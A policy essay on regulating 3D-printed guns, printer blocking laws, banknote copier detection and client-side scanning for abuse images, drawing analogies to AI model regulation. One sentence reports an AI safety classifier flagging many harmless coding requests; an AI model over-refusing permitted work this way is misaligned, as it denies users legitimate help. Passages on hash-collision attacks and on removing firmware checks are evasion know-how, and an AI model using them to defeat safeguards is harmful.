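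In 2020 the federal government moved control of most gun files to the Commerce Department, whose rules require a licence to post ready-to-print designs openly online. The states challenged the move too, but a divided Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that courts could not review it. Defense Distributed now screens visitors before sending them files and refuses people outside the United States.

None of this made the designs scarce. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Flores and Blackman (2026), put the number of downloads in the millions. CBS News reports that a 2023 study found more than 2,100 designs for printed guns online, some on mainstream services such as Google Drive and GitHub.

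### New Jersey's law and the First Amendment

In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to print a gun or gun part without a manufacturer's licence. It also banned selling or giving an unlicensed person in the state a digital design that can program a printer to make one. Both are second-degree crimes, which normally carry five to ten years in prison. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, points out that somebody running a server in Florida or overseas could face charges if a New Jersey resident downloaded such a design from it.

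Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that all computer code is speech. The Third Circuit unanimously rejected this in February 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026), writing for the court, held that the First Amendment covers code only if the use that the law restricts involves expressing ideas. In *Junger*, one of the encryption cases, the Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score, which is expression even though most people cannot read it. Krause answered that a score has no purely functional use, whereas some code only makes a machine do something.

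Courts in the Third Circuit must therefore examine what a file does, who is sending it to whom, and what it communicates. The judges did not decide whether gun designs pass this test, because the company's complaint had not explained what its files were or how people used them, and the company had turned down a chance to add those details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection, because the court accepted that some code is speech.

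The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Flores and Blackman have asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict with *Junger*. New Jersey filed its response on 25 November (Supreme Court, 2026, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey*), and the justices have not yet said whether they will take the case.

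If the ruling stands, it will help any state within the Third Circuit that wants to restrict model weights, because the developer would have to show that publishing them communicates ideas. Krause also wrote that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment. A ban on a model altered to write ransomware would probably be easier for a state to defend than a ban on a general-purpose model.

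### Serial numbers and bans

A home-made gun without a serial number is often called a ghost gun because police cannot trace it to a buyer. Federal law generally lets anyone who may own a gun make one for personal use without a licence, a background check or a serial number. It requires a licence to make guns for sale, and it bans guns that metal detectors cannot detect.

About a third of the states have banned or regulated guns without serial numbers, known as ghost guns, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). The gun-control group Giffords lists several new laws from 2026. Colorado banned printing guns or their parts, except by licensed manufacturers and dealers. Maine banned the sale of ghost guns and adopted a serial-number rule for privately made guns. Virginia approved a ban on ghost guns in April, and New York has passed a law aimed at the printers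 themselves.

A serial-number rule lets hobbyists keep building guns, but a ban on making them does not. Under either law, police who find an unmarked home-made gun usually have evidence of an offence without having to prove what its owner meant to do with it.

States are also suing suppliers. In July 2026, New Jersey sued a Pennsylvania man it accuses of being one of the largest sellers of ghost gun products (Law360's *New Jersey AG Targets Pa. Ghost Gun Kit Seller*). California has sued companies and individuals for allegedly distributing code for printing guns (California Insider's *California Sues Companies for Supporting Ghost Gun Manufacturing*).

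### The federal rule on kits

Most ghost guns of the past decade came from kits, which were nearly complete guns that many buyers could finish in less than half an hour. The law did not treat these kits as firearms, so sellers did not have to check who was buying them. The Trace (2024), a news organisation that covers gun violence, reports that one company, Polymer80, made more than 88% of the ghost guns with an identifiable maker that were recovered at crime scenes from 2017 to 2021.

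In August 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, began to treat a kit as a firearm if the buyer could readily turn it into a working gun. Sellers then had to get a licence, add serial numbers, run background checks and keep records. Opponents argued that the Gun Control Act of 1968 did not give ATF this power.

The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion cited a kit sold as "Buy Build Shoot". Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that a kit of parts does not meet the Act's definition of a firearm, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court upholds Biden-era ATF rule for ‘ghost guns’*. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, and Howe's *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* notes that the justices left room for later disputes about particular products. A kit that takes special skill or tools to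 finish may fall outside the rule, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

The rule does little about someone who downloads a design and prints a gun for personal use, because no company sells that person a kit.

### What happened after the kit rule

| Year | Home-made guns and devices reported to ATF | California crime guns without serial numbers | California crime guns with serial numbers |
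|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 1,950 | 44,145 |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 3,369 | 42,822 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 13,251 | 47,221 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 12,440 | 46,752 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 10,603 | 46,978 |
| 2025 | – | 8,877 | 46,288 |

The national figures come from ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, and the state figures from the California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026). Part of the national rise came from police learning to recognise and report ghost guns, though many departments still don't report all they find. Even in 2023, home-made guns accounted for only about 4% of the 654,064 traces that police requested from ATF.

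The national count does not separate printed guns from kits. It also includes conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. ATF counted 2,924 of these in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023, and this rise kept the total nearly level. The rest of the count, the guns that the kit rule was meant to control, fell 11%, from 24,308 to 21,674, in the rule's first full year.

In California, the number of crime guns without serial numbers fell by 33% between 2021 and 2025, while the number with serial numbers fell by only 2%. If everyone who could no longer buy a kit had found an ordinary gun instead, police would probably have recovered more ordinary guns. However, gun violence was falling over the same years, which could have hidden some switching to ordinary guns. Good Morning America reports that Baltimore police recovered more than 500 ghost guns in 2022 and 309 in 2024,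 and that officials there credit the federal, state and local restrictions on kits.

The federal rule was not the only cause of California's decline. The state passed a stricter law in 2022, and governments had begun suing kit makers before that. Polymer80 effectively shut down after being sued and losing much of its market.

Hardly any research isolates the effect of the laws. In *Tracking the Untraceable*, a paper from Duke University's public policy school, Newman (2025) found significantly fewer firearm homicides after states regulated ghost guns, but recommended repeating the analysis when more data became available. A California study summarised in Bearing Arms' *Study Claims 'Ghost Guns' Not Linked to Increase Homicides* (2026) found no link between ghost guns and homicide rates. That study was about the guns rather than the laws, so the two results don't directly conflict. If killers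 mostly use ghost guns in place of other guns, serial numbers may help police trace the weapons without reducing the number of murders.

Police are finding more printed guns. The gun-control group Everytown collected figures from about two dozen police departments, which recovered just over 30 in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Gun safety advocates warn of a surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons*. Some of the people who made these guns may have switched from kits, but printers have also become cheaper and better. The increase is still small compared with California's fall of nearly 4,400 guns. Better national figures may follow, because ATF changed its tracing system in August 2024 to record printed guns better.

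### Prosecutions in Britain and Japan

Great Britain has banned almost all private handguns since 1997, and people need a police certificate for most other guns. The law applies however somebody makes the gun. In October 2017 police on a drugs raid at the London home of Tendai Muswere, a student, found parts of a printed gun that could fire a lethal shot. Muswere said it was for a university film project. He pleaded guilty to making a firearm and received three years in prison in 2019. The police believed this was the first British conviction for making a gun on a 3D printer.

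Britain's Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 also made it an offence to possess a template for a printed gun in circumstances that give reasonable grounds to suspect its use in serious crime. This gives someone who downloads a design out of curiosity more protection than section 72 gives someone who has an AI image generator made for abuse, because section 72 does not require suspicious circumstances.

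Japan allows very few civilians to own any gun. Yoshitomo Imura, who worked at a technical college, had posted videos of his printed guns online. In April 2014 police found five printed guns at his home in Kawasaki. Two could fire lethal rounds, but police found no ammunition. A court sentenced him to two years in prison that October.

In 2022 a man killed Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun that was homemade but not 3D-printed. He had made the ammunition too, so even Japan's strict gun controls could not stop him. In 2024 the Japanese parliament made it a crime to publicly encourage illegal gun possession, which can include posting gun-making instructions online.

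Police found Muswere's gun by chance, and Imura had shown his publicly. American investigations described by ATF also began with something other than the printing. In Wisconsin, officers investigating a convicted felon who traded home-made guns for methamphetamine found printers in his basement. He received 46 months in prison. In Ohio, investigators looking into violent extremism found social media posts about making and selling guns, and one of the two suspects received 71 months. The charges in both cases concerned possessing or selling illegal weapons, so prosecutors didn't need a law against the design files.

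### The right to make a gun

Gun-rights groups argue that Americans have made their own guns since colonial times, and that the Second Amendment protects making guns as well as owning them. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. That year a federal judge in Delaware blocked parts of the state's ban on making and possessing untraceable guns. In 2024 a judge in Colorado refused to block a law that requires serial numbers. These were early rulings, but they suggest that serial-number rules are more likely than bans to survive a court challenge.

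The Third Circuit did not settle the question in the New Jersey case, because nobody in the lawsuit claimed to have tried to print a gun and been prevented. On 2 December 2026, the Supreme Court heard arguments about bans on assault weapons (Brownlee, 2026, *What to Watch in the Supreme Court’s Assault Weapons Bans Case*). The Court's decision may show how much freedom states have to ban whole categories of weapon.

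The public-safety argument for these laws is that home-made guns let people avoid the checks they would face in a shop. Everytown Law warns that anyone could print a gun in a basement without a background or age check. Among home-made guns reported to ATF for which the holder's age was known, the share held by people under 18 rose from 3.8% in 2017–2021 to 6% in 2022–2023.

Opponents reply that criminals will ignore the laws. The Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* (2026) reports that law enforcement officials and other experts doubt that bans do much to stop them. The fall in ghost guns after 2022 is good evidence against this objection to the kit rule, because some of the people who had relied on kits intended to commit crimes. The objection is stronger against a ban on private printing, because law-abiding hobbyists will stop but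 the police cannot see what anyone else is printing at home.

The laws also differ in how much they intrude on privacy. The kit rule requires a buyer to pass the same check as any customer of a gun shop, and the police do not have to enter anyone's home. A serial-number rule makes a home-made gun traceable, which some owners dislike because they don't want the government to know what they have. A ban on printing intrudes further if police search homes based on a purchase or a download. Restricting files can affect people who never make a gun, including researchers and the operators of ordinary websites. Gun Owners of California's *Legislative Update* objects that a 2025 California law on ghost guns and digital files imposes civil liability well beyond actual firearms.

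The kit rule seems well justified, since it coincided with a substantial fall in ghost guns and still lets law-abiding people build guns. Serial-number rules are a reasonable addition. The case for banning the files is much weaker, because they are still easy to find after 13 years of attempts to ban them.

### Why guns are easier to police than AI models

A gun must be a physical object to hurt anyone, so police may find it in a car, at an airport or at a crime scene, and its owner cannot delete it. A model, by contrast, can stay encrypted on a hard drive, and its output may also be only a file.

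Guns also need ammunition, which Britain and Japan control separately. The closest equivalents for AI are the synthetic DNA that an attacker might need for a biological weapon and the expensive hardware that runs the largest models. A person writing scam messages or making fake nude pictures on a home computer needs neither.

Existing gun licensing also helps, because an officer who finds an unlicensed handgun in London doesn't have to establish what it is for. Owning a general-purpose AI model requires no comparable licence, so the officer learns almost nothing from finding one on a laptop. Even a gun design is easier to regulate than a general-purpose model, because it has far fewer uses.

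The kit rule would transfer better to AI. It applied to companies that had known addresses and money to lose, and whose products let customers manage without much skill. The same is broadly true of a business that sells a nudification app or a model altered to produce abuse images, and British offences already target the suppliers of such tools. These rules would mainly stop casual offenders, and would stop fewer of them as models become easier to run at home, just as cheaper and better printers may weaken the kit rule.

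## New York and California's rules for 3D printers

In 2026 New York and California passed laws on the sale of 3D printers that would require the machines to block the printing of guns. Most gun laws apply instead to the person who makes, sells or owns a weapon. New York acted first, according to Lieb's *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (2026). Neither requirement has taken effect, and each will only do so if experts first conclude that a printer can distinguish a gun part from a lawful object.

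### New York's sales ban

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May as part of the state budget. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) will ban the sale or delivery of any printer in the state that lacks blocking technology. A companion section, the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines this technology as hardware or software that checks every design before printing and stops the job if it would produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames, any "major component of a firearm" and parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. The definition of a printer also covers computer-controlled milling machines, which cut a shape out of solid material.

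A working group of specialists in printing, AI, firearms and product safety must first recommend standards. The state had 90 days from the section's start date to convene the group, which then has a year to report. Officials then have nine months to write the rules. The ban begins a year after they publish them, which will be around the middle of 2029 if everyone takes all the time allowed. But if the working group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, officials need not write any rules until it decides otherwise.

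The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by them can sue. A penalty of $5,000 per product applies only to "gun industry members", so a shop that sells printers but no guns may not owe it. Gunsmiths with both a state and a federal licence can buy a printer without the block if the attorney general approves.

### California's wait for a technical standard

California's AB 2047 became law on 26 September. The original bill had fixed deadlines in 2028 and 2029. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* reports that late amendments made the law depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. The final text (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026) requires the state's Department of Justice to check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If a published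 standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to write rules. Selling a printer without the technology becomes unlawful a year later. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

Legislative staff heard that ASTM would publish a few months before September 2028, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). If it does, and the department takes its full two years, the ban will start in about mid-2031.

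The amendments also removed the penalties. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the June version would have fined sellers up to $25,000 per violation and made it a crime to disable the block to make guns. Officials might still be able to seek penalties under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

People who already own a printer can keep using it, because the law restricts only sales and other paid transfers. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that existing machines are exempt. The June version also exempted private resales of older printers, but the final text does not, so anyone who sells a used printer after the ban starts may break the law unless the department makes an exception. Everytown's *California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation to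 Stop 3D Printed Guns* describes the law as focused on consumer printers, but the amendments also dropped exemptions for aerospace, medical and other engineering companies, leaving only the one for printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone selling or delivering a printer or milling machine | Manufacturers and anyone selling a printer |
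| What the printer must detect | Guns, major components, unfinished frames, machine-gun conversion parts | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices |
| What triggers the duty | State rules, after a working group's advice | An ASTM standard, then state rules |
| Penalties | Court orders and damages; $5,000 per product for gun industry members | None stated |
| Likely start | 2029 or later | About 2031, if at all |

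### How a printer could recognise a gun part

A printed object starts as a 3D model, which somebody draws or downloads. Software called a slicer divides the model into thin layers and converts them into movement instructions. The printer's built-in software, its firmware, then carries out the instructions. A check could run in the slicer, in the firmware or on a company's server.

The simplest check computes a short digital fingerprint of each file and looks for an exact match in a list of known gun designs. This would almost never block a harmless object, but it would miss any design that isn't on the list and any copy that differs even slightly. Hobbyists routinely resize parts or save them in another format, so many copies would be missed even though nobody had tried to disguise them. More than 2,000 gun designs are already online, and somebody would have to keep adding new ones to the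 list. New York's law lets the state build a library for this purpose, including scans of guns that police have seized.

Software could instead compare shapes, which would catch altered copies and some new designs. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, likened this to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photo. The software would still miss a part that looked unlike anything in its library, and it would block some legitimate objects. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that harmless pipes can look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hook might resemble a part for converting a gun to automatic fire. Toys and film props are also a problem because their makers want them to look like guns.

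Because so few prints are gun parts, most refusals could be mistakes even if the software had a low error rate. Suppose people in a state start a million prints a month, of which 100 are gun parts. Software that caught 90% of the gun parts and wrongly stopped 0.1% of everything else would block 90 gun parts and about 1,000 lawful objects, so roughly 92% of its refusals would be mistakes. For half of its refusals to be correct, the software could wrongly stop only about one lawful print in 11,000.

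Nobody seems to have published test results showing how close current software comes to that. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, cites printing professionals who say that the technology does not exist and cannot be built. Staff of the California Senate Committee on Public Safety found no performance standards for it. A convincing test would run the software on many ordinary designs and on gun designs that its developers had not seen, and the published results would show how often it flagged ordinary designs and how often it missed guns.

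### Where the check would run

A check in the printer's firmware would apply to print jobs prepared in any program. But the firmware receives movement instructions instead of the original 3D model, and most home printers have little computing power. A firmware check would therefore probably miss more guns and block more harmless objects than a check on a more powerful computer.

Preparation software has the whole 3D model and usually runs on an ordinary computer. But if the check ran there, the printer would have to reject jobs from any other program, even for harmless objects. Many people use free, open-source programs that anyone may modify, and these might stop working. California's June version directed regulators to consider a "handshake", in which the printer accepts a job only after an approved checking program has authorised it. This might let people keep using independent programs,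 but an owner who can rewrite the printer's firmware could also remove the requirement.

A server could use the latest library and more demanding software, but customers would have to upload their designs. If the connection failed, the printer would either stop working or print without a check. Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* suggests that smaller manufacturers might pay another company to check designs, which could lead to a charge for every print.

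A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told California senators that checking files on a server was the only feasible option, because printers lack the computing power to do it themselves. That claim seems too strong, since a slicer on a home computer could at least compare files with a downloaded list. But a downloaded list would be harder to keep private, and New York forbids anyone with access to its library from publishing the contents, so companies may prefer to keep the designs on their own servers.

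### Stopping casual makers

Supporters accept that some people will get past the block. They expect most would-be gun makers to give up when the printer blocks the job, an argument Barros Farrar sets out in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. California's police chiefs add that a block prevents the gun from being made, while prosecution usually comes after someone has made it and perhaps used it.

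Everytown is particularly worried about teenagers, who can't legally buy the guns they print. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee about a San Jose teenager arrested with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns, some of them machine guns. By then the teenager was no longer a casual maker and might well have found a way round a simple check, but a block could have stopped the first attempt. The British search advertisements similarly seem to have worked mainly on people who had not yet bought a denial-of-service attack.

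The drop in untraceable guns after the federal rule on kits also suggests that inconvenience matters. But that rule cut off new supplies from known sellers, while a print block would leave existing printers as they are, so any effect would grow only as people replaced their machines. Lieb reports an industry estimate of more than 3 million printers worldwide.

Manufacturers could act sooner. In June, 20 prosecutors asked Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge to add blocking voluntarily, according to Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026). Barros Farrar expects manufacturers to put the block in every printer they sell because New York and California together are a large enough market. That would extend both the benefit and the restriction to other states. By Everytown's count, 11 states generally ban printed guns and six more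 require serial numbers. In most of the others, the block would stop jobs that the printer's owner could lawfully carry out.

### Objections from digital-rights groups and printer users

The laws' opponents include EFF, the ACLU's California branch, repair groups, community workshops, several aerospace companies and gun-rights organisations. They mainly object that software would inspect every print job to find a few guns. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) calls the required program surveillance software. Neither law's printer provisions require manufacturers to report blocked jobs to the police. But a company that checks designs on its server could keep records, and investigators could later demand them. Prints can reveal a medical condition, an unreleased product or somebody's politics.

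Critics also expect the list to grow. Barros Farrar mentions printed whistles used at protests against immigration raids, along with spare parts and fan art that companies might want to block to protect their intellectual property. There are no current plans to extend the list, and a legislature would probably have to approve any compulsory extension. But manufacturers could extend it voluntarily, and a company that sells expensive spare parts would have a reason to ask them to.

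The harm to open-source firmware is more immediate. Owners modify it to repair old machines, improve print quality or add features. A strict standard would require manufacturers to lock the firmware so that nobody can remove the check, which would also prevent those lawful changes. A looser standard would allow them but stop fewer determined gun makers. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association supports the two laws. But he said blocking is "not going to work" because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere.

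There may be a constitutional problem too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff considered whether requiring manufacturers to install particular software would compel speech. They thought the software was arguably functional rather than expressive, but found the case law unsettled.

The benefit is probably small, and its size depends on how many printed guns come from beginners using well-known designs. A check against a list of known designs, run on the owner's own computer with no reporting and no firmware lock, might stop some of those beginners with little burden on anyone else. Sending every design to a server would be hard to justify without much better evidence that it prevents crime.

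### Why copiers can recognise banknotes

Colour copiers have blocked the copying of banknotes for decades. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that one copier stopped when it detected a repeated pattern of five small rings, which appears on euro notes and several other currencies. In 2004 Adobe confirmed that its image editor, Photoshop, also detected banknotes, using software from a group of central banks.

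Central banks have the unusual advantage of designing the object that the machine has to recognise. They can put the same mark on every note, and a copier needs to detect only that mark. It does not need to identify the user's purpose, because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to copy a banknote at full size and in colour. American law does allow colour pictures that are much larger or smaller than the real note, so the block inconveniences some artists and teachers. Relatively few companies made colour copiers, and their customers rarely replaced the built-in software. The copier could also check the page without sending it anywhere.

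Even with these advantages, the block has not ended home counterfeiting. The US Secret Service attributed about 60% of the counterfeit money it recovered in the country in 2013 to inkjet and laser printers, compared with less than 1% in 1995. Printers had become much cheaper and better, and some of them probably lacked the check. Manufacturers also added a more intrusive measure to many colour laser printers, which put tiny yellow dots on every page that encode the machine's serial number. The dots can help police trace a forged note, but they can also help identify whoever printed an anonymous leaflet.

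A machine can therefore enforce a rule well if four conditions hold:

- the forbidden thing has a fixed, recognisable mark;
- almost nobody has a lawful reason to make or use it;
- a few manufacturers control nearly all the machines, and owners seldom change the software;
- the check can run on the machine without revealing what else its owner does.

Printed guns fall short on the first three conditions. Their designers keep releasing new files and have no reason to mark them. Many lawful objects have similar shapes, and people can replace a printer's firmware or build their own machine. Checking files on the owner's computer may be possible, but its accuracy is unclear without published tests.

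### Recognising a forbidden AI model or use

A computer could recognise an unaltered copy of a forbidden AI model by its fingerprint. But users constantly fine-tune models, merge them or compress them to fit smaller machines, and each change gives the file a new fingerprint. Nobody who trains a model to make abuse images will add a mark that identifies it. A list of fingerprints would therefore catch people who downloaded a well-known abuse model and left it unchanged, but would miss private or altered versions. Software could look for similar weights instead, as shape matching looks for similar parts. However, offenders often start from a popular general-purpose model, so the software might also flag the lawful original.

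A narrow ban would more easily meet the condition about lawful use. Blocking a model made for child abuse images would prevent very little lawful use, but blocking a general-purpose model would mostly affect innocent people. Blocking only a general-purpose model's harmful uses would require software on the computer to classify each request by its purpose. This is difficult because a fraudster and a company training its staff to spot fraud might ask for the same phishing email. Providers of hosted models already screen requests this way and make mistakes. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests.

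A handful of companies make most operating systems and AI chips, so a government would have fewer firms to regulate than it would with 3D printers. But personal computers run whatever software their owners install, including free operating systems that no single company controls. To stop determined offenders from removing a check, manufacturers would have to lock down every computer, and all owners would lose the ability to change their own software. Phones are already more restricted, but they can't run the largest models.

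Privacy also depends on whether the computer checks the model or its use. It could check a model file once, when the owner first loads it, without reading anything the owner writes. Checking use would mean reading every request and answer, including medical questions and private letters. Many people run a model at home to keep such things from a company, so sending them to a server would defeat the purpose. Checking on the device against a list of known abuse models would intrude far less, but owners would still have to trust whoever controlled the list, as with proposals to scan private photographs.

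## Scanning for illegal images on people's own phones

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies already checked pictures on their own servers, but Apple planned to run the search on the customer's own device, which is called client-side scanning. It abandoned the plan 16 months later, but European governments are still arguing about whether messaging services may do something similar. The British government wants phones to block nude pictures when the user is a child.

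### Hashes and classifiers

To find copies of known illegal pictures, a program computes a short code, called a hash, from each image file and looks for it in a list of those pictures' hashes. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) reports that NCMEC, which receives American companies' reports of abuse images, has shared more than nine million hashes. A company can use them to check for the pictures without having copies.

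An exact hash is the same kind of fingerprint that a 3D printer could use to recognise a known gun file. It almost never matches the wrong picture, but changing a single pixel prevents a match.

A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like, so small changes to the picture have little effect on it. A simple version shrinks the picture to eight rows of nine grey squares and notes whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. The eight comparisons in each row produce a code of 64 ones and zeros in total. Resizing the picture changes few of them. A scanning program might treat two pictures as the same if their codes differ in five places or fewer. A looser limit would catch more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known perceptual hash for abuse images, uses a more elaborate method.

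Neither kind of hash matching can detect a newly generated AI image, because the image's hash is not on any list yet. Until it is, only a classifier, software trained on labelled examples to estimate what a picture shows, can flag the image. If an organisation such as the IWF later finds the image and lists its hash, matching can detect further copies.

Classifiers make far more mistakes than hash matching. Wilde reports that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tested research classifiers on seized material and found false-positive rates of 5% to 7%. The prosecutors had set the classifiers to miss as little illegal material as possible. Such classifiers flag babies in nappies and flowers.

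Wilde also argues that nobody can establish a classifier's error rate on previously unidentified abuse images, because nobody can assemble a representative sample of them. This is convincing for the images a classifier misses but less so for false alarms, since a company can have people check what the software flagged and publish how often it was wrong.

### Apple's plan

Under Apple's plan, the phone would compute a perceptual hash, called NeuralHash, for each photo before uploading it to iCloud. It would compare the hash with an encrypted list of known abuse images and attach the encrypted result to the upload. The phone could not decrypt the result, so its owner would not learn whether a photo had matched.

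Apple would not be able to open any of the results until about 30 photos had matched, because each match would give it only one piece of the digital key. An employee would then look at small copies of the matching photos. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC. Customers who turned off iCloud Photos would avoid the check.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches among 100 million harmless photos. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million. A customer with 100,000 photos should then expect

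100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1

false matches, a long way short of 30. Even a library of a million photos would produce only about one. But the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and parents often take ten nearly identical pictures of the same child. If one of those matched by accident, the others might too. The employee's check would probably prevent a false report, but only after a stranger had seen the photos.

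Someone could also cause false matches on purpose. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and made pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that a second, secret hash on its servers would catch such false matches.

In October 2021, 14 security researchers, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a criticism of client-side scanning in general. They argued that offenders could study the software on their own phones and alter pictures until they no longer matched the list of illegal images. They also argued that owners could not check which pictures were on the list, that a government could demand that political material be added, and that the software would give hackers something new to attack. *Encryption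 and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net, says that in their view such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

Apple had promised to use only hashes supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries, and to refuse any government that wanted it to scan for more. The two-country rule would stop one organisation from quietly adding a picture, but a company cannot promise that the law will stay the same, as Britain's secret order on encrypted backups later showed.

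Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later said scanning could create new openings for data thieves and lead to demands for wider searches. Because it dropped the plan, Apple continued to find very little. It made 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023, while Google made about 1.5 million.

The plan would have done almost nothing about new AI images, because it relied entirely on a list of known ones.

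### A classifier applied to a billion pictures a day

Suppose a messaging service carries a billion pictures a day, of which 10,000 are new abuse images. A classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The share of flags that are wrong is

f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + sp]

where p is the proportion of pictures that are illegal (0.00001), s the proportion of illegal pictures caught (0.9) and f the proportion of lawful pictures wrongly flagged (0.001). The classifier would correctly flag 9,000 pictures and wrongly flag about a million, so 99.1% of its flags would be wrong.

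| Lawful pictures wrongly flagged | Wrong flags per day | Correct flags per day | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 million | 9,000 | 99.98% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 9,000 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 53% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

The first row uses the lower German figure. The second row is close to a claim by the children's charity Terre des Hommes. Its *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023) puts the accuracy of AI tools for unseen material at 99.9%, without saying what kind of accuracy it means. The charity also gives an error rate of one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA. At that rate, matching a billion pictures a day would produce one false match every 50 days. Wilde cautions that there is no published method for another industry figure for matching, one error in a trillion, and that independent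 researchers cannot test the tools on the real database.

Human reviewers could check the flagged pictures before anyone contacted the police. At ten seconds a picture, a million flags a day would require about 350 reviewers working eight-hour days, which a large company could afford. The loss of privacy would be a bigger problem than the expense. Software looking for child abuse is most likely to wrongly flag pictures of children in the bath, teenagers at the beach and young-looking adults, so strangers would see many of the pictures that people most want to keep private.

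### A father's photographs for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video appointment, and a doctor prescribed antibiotics. The father's Android phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Kashmir Hill told the story in the *New York Times* in 2022, identifying him only as Mark.

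Google reported Mark and closed his account two days after he took the pictures. He lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photos. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigating officer concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account.

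A Google employee had reviewed the pictures before the company reported him, so human review does not always correct a classifier's mistake. The pictures did show a child's genitals, but they were taken for an innocent reason that was not visible in them.

Software can also identify a picture correctly and still lead police to the wrong person. In 2024 prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because hackers had taken over people's social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it. According to Wilde, the unit has 13 prosecutors for this work, and each already completes more than a thousand investigations a year.

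### The European negotiations

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order online services to search private messages, including encrypted ones, for abuse images. Critics call the proposal "chat control". The European Parliament said in 2023 that a judge should have to approve each order. In November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory searches from their version, but they want to give companies a permanent right to scan voluntarily.

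Companies already scan unencrypted messages under temporary EU rules. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 in March 2026. The rules lapsed on 3 April. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning anyway. The EU restored the rules in July. They now run until 3 April 2028 and exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

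Negotiators hope to agree on the permanent law on 8 December 2026, but at the start of the month they remained far apart. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children online for sex). Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, and only among specific users. Its version would protect people like Mark much better, but would rule out searching for newly generated AI images.

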